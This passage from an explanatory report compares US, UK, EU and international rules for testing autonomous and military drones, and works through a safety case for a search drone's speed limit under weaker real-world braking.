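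These requirements come from the directive's January 2023 text. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The department must then review the directive every year to reflect changes in AI capabilities, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would protect troops if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. Developers should therefore check which version applies before they plan tests.

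Non-binding guidance has had an uneven effect. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO asked officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six principles in a 2021 memo, which stress verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the principles. But four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest.

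### British and international defence policy

Staff at the UK Ministry of Defence must follow *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) from a system's first concept to its disposal. A project that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it only after assessing and managing the added risk.

JSP 936 deliberately provides no scale of dependability. Confidence in a system must match the reliance placed on it, and the risk owner, the person answerable for the risk, judges whether the evidence is adequate. For example, a drone that misses 2 per cent of wires might be acceptable if an operator watches every approach, but not if nobody does.

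Its rule for civilian robots and drones bought for military use is more specific. The project must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the manufacturer designed for and those the armed forces expect, and then test how far the AI's performance drops. If an army bought the search drone, the delta would include deliberate jamming. The manufacturer's simulated flights over the valley, however many, would provide no evidence of how the drone performs under jamming.

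A 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI also calls for rigorous testing and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense counted 58 endorsing countries, not including Russia, China or India. The department interprets the declaration as requiring tests of the most dangerous uses as well as the most common ones, so a random sample of ordinary missions would not be enough.

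### Drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight

In the US, sending the search drone behind a ridge would require special permission. Under Part 107 of the aviation regulations, most commercial drones must stay within sight unless the operator obtains an individual waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). CSIS describes the rule as a significant limitation in disasters, when the area in need may stretch for dozens of miles.

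Part 107 sets numerical limits for ordinary flights, such as a normal ceiling of 400 feet above the ground, but its rules on failure are general. The pilot must check before take-off that the control links work, and must ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason. Part 107 has no separate test for loss of satellite navigation. An operator who wants to fly beyond sight therefore has to persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the particular operation is safe.

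The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposed a new Part 108 to make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The proposed rules are performance-based, which generally means that they specify a result and let the developer choose how to achieve it. For a lost link, such a rule might require the drone to stay inside an agreed area but let the developer choose between hovering and flying home. The FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) lists aircraft manufacturing, separation from other aircraft and reporting among the subjects covered. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline that month.

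In the European Union, Regulation 2019/947 puts most drone flights beyond the pilot's sight in a "specific" category, in which the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The standard method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The operator uses it to rate the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and must provide stronger evidence when the rating is higher. The operator also has to show that the radio link suits the flight and that outside services such as satellite navigation are adequate.

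SORA also limits where a failure may take the drone. In version 2.0, from 2019, no probable failure of the drone or of an outside system supporting it, including a lost link or lost navigation, may carry the drone out of its planned airspace. If a stray drone would endanger a crowd nearby, the probability of leaving that airspace must be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this through flights alone would take about 30,000 hours without the drone leaving that airspace, so operators have to rely heavily on analysis of the design. JARUS revised the method in 2024, so applicants need to check which version their authority uses.

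### Sensor limits in road vehicles

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers vehicle hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera facing a low sun may miss a pedestrian even when it works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics. By the same distinction, a drone's rangefinder has a limitation if it loses its reflection over water and a fault if its cable is broken.

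ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for the unknown ones, using simulation and tests on tracks and public roads. They set their own acceptance criterion and work out how much testing would show that the vehicle meets it. The standard does not set an accident rate that every vehicle must achieve, and it is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory.

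The table compares the documents that already apply.

| Document | Force | Disrupted links or sensors | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing guidebook | Advice | Warns of disrupted, denied and deceptive datalinks | The test programme |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Binding on the department | Names degraded communications, jamming and spoofing | Senior reviewers |
| JSP 936 | Binding on the ministry, with exceptions | Requires attention to an adversary's actions | The risk owner |
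| Part 107 | Law, with waivers | Names the control link | The FAA, for each waiver |
| SORA 2.0 | Standard route to an EU authorisation | Covers the radio link and outside services | The aviation authority, with a numerical limit in some cases |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Deals mainly with sensor and software limits | The developer |

### A safety case for the drone's speed limit

If the threshold is a matter of judgement, developers have to present their evidence so that others can examine it. They usually do this in a safety case, which the US guidebook recommends under the broader name of assurance case. UK Defence Standard 00-056, which JSP 936 cites, treats a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A good case also records and answers doubts (which safety engineers call defeaters) about that claim.

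The engineers could claim that the search drone can fly at up to 15.3 metres a second and still stop before any wire ahead, in daylight and clear air with wind below 12 metres a second. They calculated that speed using the stopping formula, with the decision made on board. As further evidence, they have 3,000 simulated approaches without a collision.

In published templates, such as the University of York's AMLAS argument patterns for machine learning, developers must justify the claim that their tests represent the conditions of use. Here, the simulated drone may brake better than the real one. Running more simulated approaches cannot rule this out, so the engineers make 60 emergency stops with the real drone over an empty field, in the strongest tailwind they expect. In the weakest stop, the drone decelerates at only 3.2 m/s², while the simulator assumed 4 m/s².

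1. With the weaker braking, the formula becomes 0.3v + v²/6.4 ≤ 34, and the speed limit falls to about 13.8 metres a second.
2. Some stops could be weaker still. After 60 stops, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of stops in these conditions would be weaker than the weakest they saw.
3. They therefore lower the limit to 13 metres a second. At that speed, the drone stops in time if it brakes at 2.8 m/s² or more.

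The claim now has a lower speed in it, and the case records why. Two other doubts need answers as well.

| Doubt | Answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The real drone brakes less well | 60 real stops and a limit of 13 m/s | Braking below 2.8 m/s² |
| The software misses a wire | 300 approaches to real wires, all detected in time | A miss rate of up to about 1 per cent |
| Haze shortens the detection range | The drone slows down when image quality falls | Whether the image score reflects the true range |

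The second row shows why a safety case cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable. If the drone meets two wires an hour, a 1 per cent miss rate means a collision every 50 flight hours on average. A risk owner might accept that for two days of rescue work but refuse it for a permanent delivery service. Reducing the collision rate to one in 10,000 hours would require a miss rate of 1 in 20,000, and demonstrating that miss rate would take about 60,000 approaches without a miss.

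### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

A threshold published in advance applies equally to every applicant and prevents developers from choosing a convenient pass mark. It is also harder to lower quietly when a project is late, a concern similar to Gallego's about compressed testing. The Accountability Office's survey gives this argument some support, since several projects had requirements that did not match voluntary principles.

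However, a failure rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. The drone's two simulated radio links had the same loss rate, but only one produced frequent long gaps. A developer who may choose the link model can easily meet nearly any lost-link threshold. An authority that sets the threshold therefore has to specify the disturbances too, but developers may then tune their systems to the known test. Keeping some scenarios secret would make this harder.

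With case-by-case judgement, risk owners can match the evidence to the mission, which is an aim of JSP 936, and can assess designs that no existing rule covers. The quality of the decisions depends on the people making them. Two risk owners may reach opposite decisions from the same safety case, and expertise is scarce. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon division that helps teach its AI guidelines was authorised to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026.

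Authorities can also combine the approaches. Part 107 sets fixed limits but allows waivers for operators who can justify exceeding some of them. For autonomous systems, fixed limits suit quantities an inspector can measure on the real machine, such as how many seconds a drone takes to react when it loses its link. Whether a simulator is accurate enough to support a claim about rare collisions depends on the mission and on what the simulator leaves out, so that decision needs a reviewer who understands both and does not work for the developer.
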